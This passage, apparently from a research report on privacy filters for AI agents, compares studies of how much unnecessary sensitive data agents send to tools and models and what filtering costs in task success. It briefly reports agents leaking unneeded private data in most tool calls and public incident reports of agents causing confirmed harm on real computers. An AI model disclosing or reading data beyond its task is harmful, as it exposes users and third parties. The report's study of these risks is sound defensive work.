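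Filters can also work on what a model sends out. Li and Xu (2026) found in *ToolMinimize* that 81% to 88% of tool calls by three older models contained unnecessary sensitive data. With explicit privacy instructions, 36% to 76% still did. Their software rewrites each call to include only what the tool needs. This would keep unnecessary data from an outside booking service, for example, but the model's provider would already have it.

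### The measured trade-off

The table compares these methods. The percentages measure different things, so they do not rank one method above another.

| Method | Type of data | Data withheld | Task success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned screens (Yu and colleagues) | Web pages with invented private details added | 90% of unneeded sensitive content | 5% of critical elements; completed tasks not measured |
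| Computed answers (Kodathala and colleagues) | Invented fitness records | 92% of the text in the whole record | None on their own questions; 6 percentage points on PHIA |
| Edited prompts, GPT-5 (Zhou and colleagues) | Real users' chats | 86% of details deleted, 9% made vaguer | None, because the search rejected worse answers |
| Rewritten tool calls (Li and Xu) | Data sent to outside tools | 81% to 92% of a privacy-cost score | No invalid calls; completed tasks not measured |
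| Audited messages, data minimization question (Wang and Zhang) | Invented messages and documents | Tasks with a disclosure fell from 47% to 20%; reading barely changed | 0.01 on a 3-point scale of helpfulness |

The small losses suggest that much of the data agents receive or disclose does not help with the task. *Capable but Careless* also supports this conclusion. In its tests, three simple measures reduced disclosure by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents included more of what the task required.

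But these results probably make the trade-off look easier than it would be on a user's own disk. Two of the five tests did not check whether an agent could finish its work, and a third discarded any edit that made the answer worse. The one clear loss appeared when AskWearables was given questions its designers had not written. Mistakes would also matter more in a mortgage search than they do in an average score, because a single missing paper leaves the application incomplete.

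### What a filter can miss

A filter has to read everything to decide what to withhold. If it runs on a home user's laptop, no company receives the unnecessary data. If an employer uses one to screen staff laptops, that reading still counts as processing under the GDPR. If the filter runs on someone else's server, the unnecessary data still goes there. AskWearables, for example, keeps each user's full record in its own vault, so the user has to trust the company that runs it.

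A filter can withhold a file the task needs or pass on one it doesn't. It could withhold the parent's letter because the letter looks like family correspondence, or pass on a psychiatric report because the report contains the word "statement". The missing letter is easier to notice, since the lender will ask for it, while nobody may ever notice that the report was shared. An agent should tell the user when a filter has withheld something that might matter, without revealing the contents to the remote model.

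Removing a fact does not always prevent a model from inferring it. In some of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a list of purchases suggests that a customer is pregnant, though no single purchase does. A filter that scores each item separately could let the whole list through. Zhou and colleagues had two other models try to guess the missing details from the edited prompts. The models recovered 3% to 8% of the deleted details and 6% to 15% of those that had been made vaguer, depending on the source of the prompts. Those rates are low, but each guess used a single prompt. Over a long session, an agent could combine clues from dozens of files. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how disclosure accumulates over many steps.

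Most of the data in these tests is also invented. This protects real people and lets researchers know which facts are private, but invented records tend to be tidier than real ones. A researcher who plants a diagnosis in a document knows where it is and has already decided that the task does not need it. On a real disk, people would disagree about whether the task needs some of the files.

None of these tests let an agent freely explore a real home folder. Zhang and colleagues came closest. Some of their cases used real Word, Excel and PDF files, but the contents were invented and the agent had at most six steps. The 290 public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues come from real computers, and 158 of them describe confirmed harm, but they cannot show how often agents misbehave.

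Agents could read unnecessary files at a higher rate on a real disk than in the tests, because a real disk has far more files to open by mistake and their names are less helpful. The rate could also be lower, because researchers often choose cases that tempt agents to fail. Volunteers could let researchers test agents on their own disks, but they could not consent for the friends, relatives and clients whose letters are there. Researchers could avoid that problem by inventing a large home folder full of duplicates, badly named scans and made-up messages from other people, which would still be much harder to search than anything in these tests.
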